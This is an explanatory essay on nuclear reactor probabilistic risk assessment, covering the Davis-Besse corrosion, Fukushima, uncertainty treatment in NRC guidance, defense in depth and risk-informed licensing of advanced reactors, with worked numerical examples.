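Nobody knows exactly how close the lining at Davis-Besse was to bursting. Oak Ridge National Laboratory first calculated that it could have held twice the operating pressure and lasted at least another year. The laboratory then tested mock cavities in a spare vessel head, and one burst at 2,000 pounds per square inch, below the plant's operating pressure of 2,185.

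During the long shutdown that followed, engineers found two more defects at Davis-Besse. After a large leak, emergency pumps eventually have to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump, and the same debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The pump defect and the unsuitable paint dated from the plant's construction, so they were the kind of undiscovered design and construction error that Lochbaum had criticized PRAs for leaving out.

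The NRC analysed all three problems together under a programme it had set up in 1979, in response to the Lewis review, to estimate how close past events came to damaging a core. The *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage over the year before the discovery at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. That was more than the models normally attributed to the entire US fleet in a year, since 100 reactors with a typical CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ have a combined expected 5 × 10⁻³ core-damage accidents a year.

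One sequence accounted for 4.8 × 10⁻³ of the 6 × 10⁻³. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 0.03 chance that the damaged head would cause a large leak during the year, a 0.2 chance that the sump would then clog, and a 0.8 chance that the operators could not cope. In separate calculations, the head alone added somewhat more than 10⁻⁴, while the sump alone and the pumps alone each added a few times 10⁻⁶ on a best estimate. The combined risk was much higher than the sum of the separate risks because the weak head made a large leak more likely and the other defects could disable the response to it.

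These inputs were uncertain, and experts had to estimate how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it grew. Under other assumptions about the sump, the total ranged up to several percent. The Associated Press' *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor* (2004) reported that the NRC ranked the damage among the five most serious US events since Three Mile Island.

### Whose fault: the model's or the decision-makers'?

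The model's main fault was that it omitted corrosion. It covered only cracks that could eject a nozzle, and left out the lengthwise cracks that caused most of the leakage. It also assumed that the sump and pumps would work. The staff did not calculate an uncertainty range, and GAO's consultants thought a proper one would have been so wide that the estimate was of little value.

There had, however, been warnings that such corrosion was possible. As leaking water evaporates, the acid in it becomes more concentrated, and industry tests published in 1998 had shown how quickly that acid could attack hot steel. NRC staff believed instead that water leaking at about 600°F would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. French regulators already treated the problem as serious. In 1994 the NRC had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but that the damage would take at least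 six to nine years to become dangerous. FirstEnergy later estimated that its nozzle had leaked for six to eight years. An NRC inspector at the plant had access to photographs of rust on the head but did not know what rust there could mean.

The people who built the model lacked knowledge that others had, including some in the same agency. The completeness uncertainty at Davis-Besse was mostly a failure to pass information along, which a better model-building process could have reduced, although the term is often taken to mean surprises that nobody could foresee.

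The decision-makers also made mistakes of their own. Their risk estimate exceeded their own limits, but they found reasons to accept it. They required proof that only a shutdown could provide, relied on concessions that hardly affected the danger, and took a year to write down their reasons. Officials later disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered; some had relied on it and one had ignored it. GAO faulted the NRC for giving them no guidance on how to weigh a calculated risk against other evidence. It recommended that the NRC provide this guidance and define a process for shutdown decisions. It did not say that the decision was necessarily wrong, given what officials knew.

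The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was unbalanced. It said that it had to rely on owners for complete and accurate information, and that its existing guidance was adequate for almost all decisions. Its point about relying on owners became stronger in 2006, when FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted responsibility for employees who had misled the agency about the reactor vessel head. But false information does not explain why the NRC accepted a risk estimate above its limits. If officials had applied the guide, they would have reached the right decision even with the flawed model.

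### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Three of its six reactors were running. They shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the site. The owner had prepared for about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators and the switchboards that distributed their power. Only one generator, an air-cooled unit at reactor 6, kept running. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so the operators could not read their instruments. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next four days.

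A typical PRA of the time was weak on external floods and on accidents at several reactors at once, and Fukushima involved both. Analysts had put most of their effort into failures inside the plant, and they modelled one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, the reactors needed the same crews and equipment, and each accident made the next one harder to prevent. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged a cable workers had just laid to power reactor 2, and an explosion at reactor 3 wrecked the hoses and fire engines meant to cool reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 drifted through shared pipes and blew up the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core.

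The blackout sequence at the invented two-diesel plant has a calculated frequency of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but that calculation leaves out flooding. If a flood with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year disabled every generator, cut the grid connection and swamped the switchboards, so that nobody could restore power in time, it alone would cause core damage at that frequency, 7.4 times the original figure. The total would become 1.135 × 10⁻⁴ per year, with 88 percent of it from the flood.

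The result depends on how much the flood hampers recovery. If the operators still restored power nine times in ten, the flood would add only 10⁻⁵. The flood contributes more than the original sequence if they fail more than 13.5 percent of the time.

Adding a generator of a different make was the best improvement in the original model, but it now barely helps if the generator stands in the same basement as the diesels. The total falls only from 1.135 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.007 × 10⁻⁴. The portable generator does much better if the owner stores it on high ground and can connect it directly to the pumps. Even with a 30 percent failure rate, it would reduce the total to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

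The flood also affects whether the owner can get relief to allow longer diesel outages. Those outages still increase CDF by 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, because the flood disables the diesels however reliable they are. An owner who had never modelled the flood would have received the relief, but including it raises the plant's total CDF above 10⁻⁴, where the NRC would not normally consider the request.

The error is greater for a site with three such plants. The chance of all three melting down in the same year would be about 2 in 10¹⁵ if their accidents were independent, but with the flood it is 1 in 10,000.

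### The US task force

The NRC set up a task force of senior staff, which reported in July 2011 in *Recommendations for Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*. The task force thought US plants could safely continue to operate, but its first recommendation was to reorganize the rules. The NRC had dealt with accidents beyond the design basis one at a time. It had a rule for station blackout, another for failure of the control rods, and voluntary industry guidelines for managing a melted core. The task force called the result a patchwork and proposed a consistent set of requirements for such accidents, based on defense in depth and using risk assessment to decide what to include.

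The commissioners postponed this recommendation to deal with more urgent ones. In March 2012 they ordered every plant to obtain portable pumps and generators, protect them from floods and earthquakes, and have enough to cool all the reactors on a site at once. Until then, many US plants had planned for a blackout of four or eight hours, but Fukushima's damaged reactors went without outside power for at least nine days. The NRC justified the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the calculated benefits exceeded the costs. It also told owners to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods.

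The broader reform made little progress. A second group, led by Commissioner George Apostolakis, proposed a similar category of requirements in 2012. In December 2013 the staff suggested a modest version, along with a formal statement of what defense in depth requires. The commissioners rejected both in May 2014 and asked the staff to reconsider them as part of a longer-term plan. By the end of 2015 the staff had concluded that the existing framework was good enough, and in March 2016 the commissioners agreed to keep it. The US response to Fukushima therefore changed the equipment and analyses required of plants, but not how the NRC combined calculated risk with its older rules.

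### The accident record

Fukushima also renewed interest in whether calculated frequencies match the accident record. In *Global Risk of Radioactive Fallout after Major Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (2012), Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence counted four meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in about 3,600 reactor-years, which they rounded to one in 5,000 to be cautious. The median US estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000.

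The comparison depends on which events one counts. Three Mile Island is missing from their list because little radioactivity escaped, although its core melted. Fukushima can count as one event or three. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that no US PRA describes. The table uses 14,500 reactor-years for every count, and its last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many events if the true frequency were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

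| What counts as an event | Events | One per | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core, including Three Mile Island | 5 | 2,900 reactor-years | 1 in 1,100 |
| The four that Lelieveld and colleagues counted | 4 | 3,600 | 1 in 150 |
| Each accident site | 3 | 4,800 | 1 in 27 |
| Each accident site except Chernobyl | 2 | 7,300 | 1 in 6 |

The first row overstates the evidence against the estimate because it treats Fukushima's three meltdowns as independent, which they plainly were not. The last row leaves out the worst accident in the industry's history. The third row is the fairest, and it suggests that 5 × 10⁻⁵ is too low for the world's reactors as a whole. Including partial melts in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the estimate look even further off. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) uses Bayesian methods to reach the stronger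 conclusion that the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence, even if safety has improved over time.

This does not show that any particular US plant's PRA is wrong. The United States has had one core melt at a large commercial reactor in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 18 percent. The US record is therefore compatible with the models, but also with much higher frequencies.

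An accident-free record can set only a loose upper bound on accident frequency. If accidents happen at random with frequency λ, the probability of none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5 percent. At that value, λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/N. The limit of 1 in 100 that the Lewis reviewers drew from 300 reactor-years follows from this rule.

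From Three Mile Island to 2016, US plants accumulated roughly 3,600 reactor-years without another core melt. That record gives a 95% upper bound of about 8 × 10⁻⁴ melts per reactor-year, some 17 times the median calculated core damage frequency. Supporting a frequency of 10⁻⁵ from experience alone would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's 440 or so reactors would need almost 700 years to accumulate that many, and major design changes during that time would weaken the evidence. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 474,000 reactor-years.

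### Can anyone verify such a number?

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers establish that technologies are safe, thinks regulators cannot know whether the very low accident frequencies calculated for reactors are right. Tests and operating experience cannot confirm frequencies this low, so regulators have to trust the calculation. The calculation depends on many judgements about what to include and which failures are independent, and there have been too few accidents to check how good those judgements are. Downer accepts that airliners have earned their reputation for extreme reliability, because airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for millions of hours and manufacturers change the designs slowly, but reactors have no comparable record.

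In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), Downer examines how experts maintained their confidence in reactor risk assessment after the accident. Some argued that the assessment had not failed, since the tsunami was larger than the plant's design basis. Others said that the failure was specific to Japan, that people had broken the rules, or that engineers had fixed the problem. Any of these arguments may be true in a given case, but Downer objects that together they can explain away any accident, so that no accident ever counts against the method.

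Apostolakis had defended PRA before Fukushima in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), written while he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the committee that had answered Lochbaum. He argued that critics attack risk-based decisions, which hardly anyone makes, while actual decisions are risk-informed and use PRA as one input among several. He did not claim that the totals were verified, and he valued PRA mainly because it reveals combinations of failures that traditional methods miss. He therefore thought decisions that use PRA should be compared with decisions made without it, which also depend on judgement about what can go wrong but leave more of that judgement unstated.

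Downer's and Apostolakis's arguments apply best to different uses of PRA, so they conflict less than they seem to. Downer's argument is strongest against uses that need the total to be right, such as the claim that a plant has room for an increase in risk because its CDF is below 10⁻⁴. The owner of the two-diesel plant can check a diesel's 5 percent failure rate against a few years of tests, but no test will reveal that the model left out a flood. Apostolakis's argument is strongest where PRA is used to find weaknesses, because a weakness is real even if the model has missed others, and the check valves at Surry needed fixing whatever the total was.

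Relief from a requirement falls between these uses, and Apostolakis's defense holds there only if inputs other than the risk estimate can block a decision. At Davis-Besse, those inputs correctly weighed against continued operation. In September 2001 the NRC staff, who did not know about the corrosion, found defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring all inadequate. Ten weeks later the NRC let the plant keep running and left no record of how those objections had been resolved.

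## 2009–2018: how much margin uncertainty requires

In April 2003, a year after workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the NRC to explain how to analyse uncertainty in a PRA. The agency issued guidance, NUREG-1855, in 2009 and later a revision, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). Licensees now know what they have to do about an uncertain estimate, but the NRC has never set a numerical limit on acceptable uncertainty.

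### Parameters, models and completeness

A PRA already accounts for chance. A diesel generator that fails to start 5 times in 100 will start on some days and not on others, and more study won't change that. NUREG-1855 is about uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, such as doubt over whether the true failure rate is 5 in 100 or 10 in 100. Drouin and colleagues divide this uncertainty into three types.

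Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input. The analyst replaces each single value with a probability distribution showing how strongly the evidence supports each possible value. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency (CDF), and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. The method is mature, and the committee wrote in *Treatment of Uncertainties Versus Point Values in the PRA-Related Decisionmaking Process* (1997) that there was "no excuse" for skipping it.

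Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave once they lose cooling. Analysts usually pick one model and then run sensitivity studies, in which they recalculate the result with the alternatives. In the two-diesel plant, suppose a more pessimistic seal model leaves the operators less time to restore power, so that they fail with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The 28 extra hours of diesel maintenance that the owner requested, a figure chosen to keep ΔCDF just under 10⁻⁶, would then raise CDF by about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The choice of seal model is a "key" uncertainty because it determines whether the owner has to show the plant's total CDF.

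The licensee only has to test reasonable alternatives, which the PRA standard defines as those broadly accepted among experts and at least as well founded as the original assumption. This limits the work, but it can exclude a correct minority view. At Davis-Besse, a sensitivity study limited to views that NRC staff accepted might not have included rapid corrosion.

Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out. If the analyst knows about the omission, a bounding analysis may show that it doesn't matter. For example, if a flood could reach the two-diesel plant's switchboards only once in ten million years, the analyst could assume that it always melts the core and add only 10⁻⁷ to the CDF. The flood with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ fails this test, so the owner would have to model it or change the request so that flooding doesn't affect the request. The NRC also allows a licensee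 to compensate for a limited model by meeting stricter limits.

None of these methods works for omissions that nobody has thought of, or for the effect of a plant's organization, which the NRC accepts that analysts cannot yet calculate. That effect could be large because one organization maintains all the equipment and trains all the operators. If poor management doubled every failure probability in the two-diesel plant, including those for the operators and the shared cause, the frequency of the blackout sequence would rise from 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.03 × 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.004) = 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about six times higher. For gaps like this, the NRC relies on defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

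### One estimate for two diesels

Parameter uncertainty can raise the calculated risk as well as make it less certain. Analysts pool test records, so both diesels normally get the same estimate, and if it is too low for one, it is too low for the other. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely values for the failure probability, 0.02 and 0.08. The mean is still 0.05, but the mean chance that both diesels fail is (0.0004 + 0.0064) ÷ 2 = 0.0034, not 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. In general, the mean of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so squaring the mean failure probability underestimates the risk by more when the possible values are more spread out.

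PRA analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of X is then exp(μ + σ²/2), whose square is exp(2μ + σ²). The mean of X² is exp(2μ + 2σ²), so multiplying the mean of X by itself gives an answer too low by a factor of exp(σ²).

Analysts usually state the spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm's 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above its median, so the error factor is exp(1.645σ) and σ is ln(error factor)/1.645.

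| Error factor | σ | exp(σ²) | Both diesels fail independently | Blackout CDF per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.0039 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 7.1 | 0.018 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row overstates the effect for these diesels. With a mean of 0.05 and an error factor of 10, almost half of the 0.018 comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Capping the curve at 1 reduces the factor from 7.1 to between 4 and 5. For equipment that fails much less often, the cap hardly matters and 7.1 is about right.

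Drouin and colleagues give an example with two valves that each fail 1.5 times in 1,000 on average. Ignoring the fact that both estimates come from the same data underestimates the mean chance of losing both valves by a factor of 2.7. The error grows when more components share an estimate. For three diesels the factor is exp(3σ²), or 3.8 even at an error factor of 3. The error can also cause PRA software to leave out combinations of failures that it should count, because the software discards those with a calculated frequency below a cutoff.

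This problem is separate from common-cause failure, and a real PRA needs to correct for both. Here the diesels fail independently, but the analyst's estimates of their failure rates share the same uncertainty. Better data on the diesels would reduce the correction for this shared uncertainty, as would replacing one diesel with an unrelated generator that has its own test record.

The correction affects some requests for relief more than others. Less frequent testing, which multiplied each diesel's failure probability by 1.2, had a ΔCDF of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. With an error factor of 3, this rises to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer maintenance outages combine a known number of extra hours with an uncertain failure rate, and their ΔCDF stays the same.

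### Means or upper percentiles

The NRC compares the mean of the analyst's CDF distribution with the limit. In 1997 Callan presented the commissioners with two alternatives. The NRC could require a high level of confidence, such as 95 percent, that the plant was below the limit, or it could compare the mean with one limit and the 95th percentile with a higher one.

The choice matters most when the estimate is very uncertain. Both plants below have a median CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a lognormal distribution:

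| | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CDF | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95th percentile | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that the CDF exceeds 10⁻⁴ | 4% | 19% |

Both plants pass if the NRC compares the mean with 10⁻⁴, although there is about a one-in-five chance that the second is actually over the limit. The second plant's mean is twice as high because of its greater uncertainty, but uncertainty raises the 95th percentile even more.

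Callan recommended the mean chiefly because the Commission had intended its safety goals to be compared with means. Switching to the 95th percentile without changing the limits would have made them much stricter. At an error factor of 10, a plant would need a mean CDF below 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and more than half of the 61 reactors in Siu and colleagues' survey would not meet that limit. Callan also noted that the mean of a typical PRA distribution already falls around the 70th to 80th percentile.

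The best argument against using a percentile is that it implies more confidence than the analysis can support. The upper end of the curve depends on somewhat arbitrary choices about its shape, and the curve covers only the uncertainties that analysts included. A 95th percentile from a Davis-Besse model without corrosion would have left out the risk from corrosion, despite the stated 95 percent confidence. The mean omits the same uncertainties and is also sensitive to the upper end of the curve, but people are unlikely to mistake it for an upper bound. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted point values for screening but thought they should not be the only basis for a decision, and that large unquantified uncertainties weakened any argument for relief.

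### Adding fires to the total

A plant's total CDF is the sum of the mean CDFs for internal events, fires, earthquakes and other hazards. The addition is mathematically correct, but the estimates may not be equally realistic. Fire is a common example, because analysts may use simple models that ignore some of the effect of extinguishing the fire. They also often give no credit to systems whose cables they have not located, because tracing every cable through a plant is expensive.

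Suppose a plant has a realistic CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ from internal events and a fire estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ that is four times too high. The calculated total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, just over the limit, but the true total is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The owner can then refine the fire model to bring the calculated total down. Drouin and colleagues want licensees to report each hazard's contribution as well as the total, so that reviewers can see which estimates are pessimistic.

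An assumption that overstates total risk can also hide an increase in risk. Suppose fires cut off the two-diesel plant's outside power once in 1,000 years. Nobody has traced diesel B's cables, so the analyst assumes that B always fails in such a fire. The calculated CDF from these fires is 0.001 × 0.052 × 0.1 = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the cables are safe, the true figure is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than ten times lower. But if the owner asks to test diesel B less often, the calculated fire CDF does not rise, because the analyst has already assumed that B fails. The calculated ΔCDF is therefore too low.

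### The seven considerations

In March 2011 the commissioners told the staff to describe defense in depth more precisely. The order came out of a dispute over whether emergency pumps could rely on pressure in the containment, as some of Monticello's do. When pumps rely on that pressure, a leak in the containment also threatens the cooling that protects another barrier. The commissioners repeated the order in 2016, and the staff carried it out in the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174.

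The NRC describes four layers of defense: a plant that withstands hazards without starting an accident, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds what the core releases, and measures such as evacuation that protect people from the rest. A licensee seeking relief has to address seven considerations:

1. Keep a reasonable balance among the layers.
2. Keep design features capable, without relying too much on staff programmes to make up for them.
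3. Keep redundancy, independence and diversity in proportion to how often a system has to act, what happens if it fails, and how uncertain both are.
4. Keep adequate defenses against common-cause failure.
5. Keep several barriers between the radioactive material and the public.
6. Keep sufficient defense against human error.
7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The owner of the two-diesel plant could make a good case for replacing one diesel with a permanently installed generator of another kind, which would preserve redundancy and add diversity. Replacing it with the portable generator would conflict with the second and sixth considerations, even if the calculated risk fell. The NRC does not let the licensee rely on PRA results alone to assess the balance among layers, because the layers exist partly to stop failures that the PRA has missed.

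The industry worried that the list would become a set of fixed tests. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the draft's word "factors" as too prescriptive, and the staff changed it to "considerations". The institute also wanted to delete the seventh consideration because nobody had defined the "intent" of a design criterion, but the staff kept it. The staff agreed that several small effects could together amount to a significant loss of defense in depth, but gave no method for adding them up. The guidance specifies the topics a licensee must discuss more precisely than the results it must achieve.

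### A fixed requirement or a response to uncertainty?

The NRC's advisers had been arguing since the 1990s about what defense in depth is for. J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis and two colleagues on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described two schools of thought in a paper attached to the committee's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999).

"Structuralists" see defense in depth as built into the regulations and the plants. Designers and regulators arrive at it by repeatedly asking what would happen if a barrier or safety feature failed. In their view, a reactor must have a containment and an emergency plan even if it is very unlikely to need them. "Rationalists" define defense in depth as the protection needed to compensate for gaps in knowledge. The regulator sets limits on risk, analysts calculate whether the plant meets them and how uncertain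 the answer is, and designers add protection where the uncertainty is too great.

A reactor with a calculated CDF of 10⁻⁶ would have a LERF of only a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ limit even if every core-damage accident led to a large early release. A rationalist who trusted the calculation could license it without a containment, but a structuralist would still require one.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the structuralist view would govern the main layers and the rationalist view the details within them. The committee used fire as an example of these details. To estimate how often a fire will destroy the cables of two redundant systems, analysts multiply the recorded frequency of fires by their own guesses at what fraction are large enough to do so and what fraction start where they could. Because these guesses are so uncertain, the committee thought strict controls and regular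 inspections made sense in those locations. The fire models also left out smoke, so the NRC might require barriers against it.

Where a PRA could measure the effect of a safety feature, the committee wanted the regulator to limit both the mean LERF and its uncertainty. A plant that exceeded the uncertainty limit would need a better containment or a lower LERF, while a plant far below the LERF limit would be allowed more uncertainty. These limits would have defined how much defense in depth was enough. The structuralist approach has no such stopping point, because one can always ask what happens if the next barrier fails too.

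An uncertainty calculation leaves out whatever the analyst has not thought of. The committee responded by setting the limit on calculated uncertainty low enough to allow for the uncertainty left out. This works only if calculated and omitted uncertainty tend to be large in the same plants, but a model can have plenty of data on pumps and valves and still omit a flood. Structuralist rules can also fail to reveal dangers. They had not revealed the one from Surry's two check valves, which the Reactor Safety Study found by analysing the plant as a whole.

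### Too much margin or too little

The committee wanted to limit defense in depth for practical reasons. It complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to the principle had delayed changes supported by risk analysis, including new limits on leakage from steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems. It also thought concern for defense in depth had made the NRC too cautious about matching quality assurance to importance, the reform that South Texas wanted. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already described traditional margins as a "heavy regulatory burden" that designers had imposed without knowing how much safety they added.

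Industry commenters made a similar complaint about the numerical limits. They told the NRC that the CDF limit of 10⁻⁴ was much stricter than the health goals behind it, and that many plants would exceed it once they counted every hazard. An owner who had modelled only internal events would have a reason not to model fires or shutdowns. Pessimistic fire estimates strengthen that reason, because the owner pays for another model and may lose relief as a result. This is a strong argument for realistic models but a weaker one for looser limits, since the hazards exist whether or not the owner models them.

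Those who think the margins are too small can point out that most of the NRC's numerical tests apply to the uncertainties it understands best. The 10⁻⁶ limit for a very small increase in CDF is also about the smallest difference a PRA can resolve. Callan acknowledged that minor changes in how analysts run the calculation could easily shift the result by more. A licensee can therefore get relief for an increase too small to measure reliably, which is reassuring only if the model includes everything the change affects. Fukushima showed how much a missing hazard can matter. Nourbakhsh, a senior adviser to the committee, proposed a new category of accidents beyond the traditional design basis. Plants would have to limit the consequences of the more frequent sequences in that category.

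The two complaints are partly about different margins. If years of test data show that a requirement on a particular pump is excessive, the NRC can relax it with little risk of surprise. It cannot use such data to show that a plant needs fewer independent layers, because the layers also protect against failures that have not yet appeared in any record. In the NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (2000), the committee and its counterpart for nuclear waste expressed this concern as "what if we are wrong?" They wanted the amount of protection to depend partly on the degree of uncertainty, but they thought that how good each layer should be was largely a value judgement and so a matter for policy. The commissioners have since made that judgement case by case. The 2018 guide does not set the kind of limit on uncertainty that the committee proposed in 1999, and "reasonable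 balance" has no numerical definition.

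## 2003–2026: licensing advanced reactors from a risk model

Owners of existing plants who want relief start from the fixed rules and ask the NRC to relax some of them. Many of those rules do not fit new kinds of reactor at all. Since 2003 the NRC has gradually accepted that developers of these reactors may start from a PRA and use it to decide which accidents the plant must withstand and which equipment needs special treatment.

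### Rules written for water

Every commercial power reactor running in the United States is cooled by ordinary water, usually at high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam, the core can run dry, and the containment has to hold the steam. The NRC's rules on pipe breaks, emergency cooling and leak-tight containments address this danger.

A sodium-cooled reactor operates at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak does not produce a burst of steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and rules for water-cooled reactors had no reason to cover these hazards. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so there is no solid core to melt. In its replies to comments on its new rule for advanced reactors, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for such a design. Without a definition of core damage,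 an analyst cannot calculate a CDF or compare it with the limit of 10⁻⁴.

Some gas-cooled designs rely mainly on ceramic coatings around tiny fuel particles to hold in radioactive material. In 2018 the Commission approved a way to judge such designs by their "functional containment", the combined effect of all their barriers. These barriers need not include a traditional containment building.

Developers could always ask for exemptions from rules that did not fit their designs. But each exemption takes time to justify, and someone still has to work out what should replace the rule, such as what a sodium reactor needs in place of the rule on pipe breaks.

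### The path to a new method

In March 2003 NRC staff asked the commissioners to settle seven policy questions about reactors not cooled by water. That June the commissioners agreed that a reliability criterion could replace the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one component fails. A designer could then show that a system was reliable enough without necessarily duplicating its parts.

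NUREG-1860, a 2007 NRC feasibility study, sketched a complete set of risk-informed rules for any type of reactor. It included a curve that set lower dose limits for more frequent accidents. The curve had steps, so a tiny change in an accident sequence's estimated frequency could move the sequence across a boundary and change its dose limit severalfold.

Industry did much of the later work through the Licensing Modernization Project, which Southern Company led and the Department of Energy helped fund. *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events* (Fleming, Wallace and Afzali, 2018) summarized the project's method for an engineering conference. The Nuclear Energy Institute then published the method as guideline NEI 18-04. In June 2020 the NRC endorsed the guideline with no significant exceptions in *Regulatory Guide 1.233*. Developers could use the method under the existing licensing rules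 but needed exemptions where those rules did not fit.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write an optional regulatory framework that would work for any reactor technology.

### Sorting accidents by frequency

Under the traditional approach, the regulator picks the design basis accidents. Under NEI 18-04, the designer builds a PRA of the proposed plant, groups similar accident sequences into families and sorts them by how often they should occur:

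- anticipated operational occurrences, at least once in 100 plant-years
- design basis events, between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years
- beyond-design-basis events, rarer than that, down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year

The designer sorts the families by mean frequency. If the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles crosses a boundary between categories, the designer has to assess the family in both. The lower cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁷ applies to the 95th percentile, so a family with a lower mean may still count if its frequency is very uncertain. The NRC warns designers not to treat this cutoff as absolute, because a small change in conditions can cause a large change in plant behavior.

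A "plant" here can contain several reactors. The PRA should include radioactive material stored outside the core and accidents that affect more than one reactor. These were two of the gaps that critics had found in older PRAs. The method also rules out any risk-significant design basis event that releases material from two or more reactors.

### The frequency–consequence target

The designer next estimates the dose that each family of sequences would give someone at the edge of the area the owner controls in the 30 days after a release begins. The designer then compares that dose with a frequency–consequence target. The dose is measured in rem, and natural background radiation gives an average person about 0.3 rem a year.

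NEI 18-04 defines the target by these anchor points, joined by straight lines on a graph with logarithmic scales:

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose allowed (rem) | Frequency × dose (rem per year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The NRC's annual dose limit for the public |
| 10⁻¹ | 1 | 0.1 | The same average dose per year |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 | Avoiding the need for evacuation or sheltering |
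| 10⁻⁴ | 25 | 0.0025 | The NRC's reference dose for design basis accidents |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 0.000375 | The safety goal for early deaths |

The last point is a dose of 750 rem once in two million years. That dose would probably kill a person who received no treatment, so in the worst case the yearly risk of death would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as the safety goal. The NRC says, however, that the point does not directly represent the goal, which the designer checks separately.

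The target is much stricter about rare, severe accidents than about frequent, mild ones. The third column falls by a factor of more than 250, whereas it would be constant if accidents with the same average dose per year counted as equally bad.

The NRC stresses that the target is not a legal limit. A family above the target shows the designer where the plant needs better equipment or a better analysis. Under the guideline, even a family well below the target is risk-significant if it reaches at least 1 percent of the target and its dose exceeds 0.0025 rem. The designer uses the 95th percentiles of both frequency and dose for this test.

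### Adding a passive cooling feature

Consider a hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor that loses its normal cooling 0.03 times a year. A pumped backup system then fails with probability 0.01. If nothing else removes the decay heat, the fuel overheats and a person at the boundary receives 100 rem. This sequence occurs 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, which makes it a design basis event. The target allows about 12 rem at that frequency, so the dose is more than eight times the target.

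The designer adds ducts that let outside air rise past the hot reactor vessel and carry heat away. This is a passive feature, meaning that it works by natural forces and needs no pumps or electricity. Suppose that it fails to remove enough heat 1 percent of the time. The original sequence then splits in two:

| Sequence | Frequency per year | Dose (rem) | Target (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: pumps fail | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 12 |
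| After: pumps fail, air cooling works | 2.97 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 12 |
| After: pumps fail, air cooling fails | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 240 |

The severe accident is as harmful as before, but crediting the air ducts lowers its estimated frequency by a factor of 100. This moves it into the beyond-design-basis category, where the target allows a larger dose. Both new sequences are within the target.

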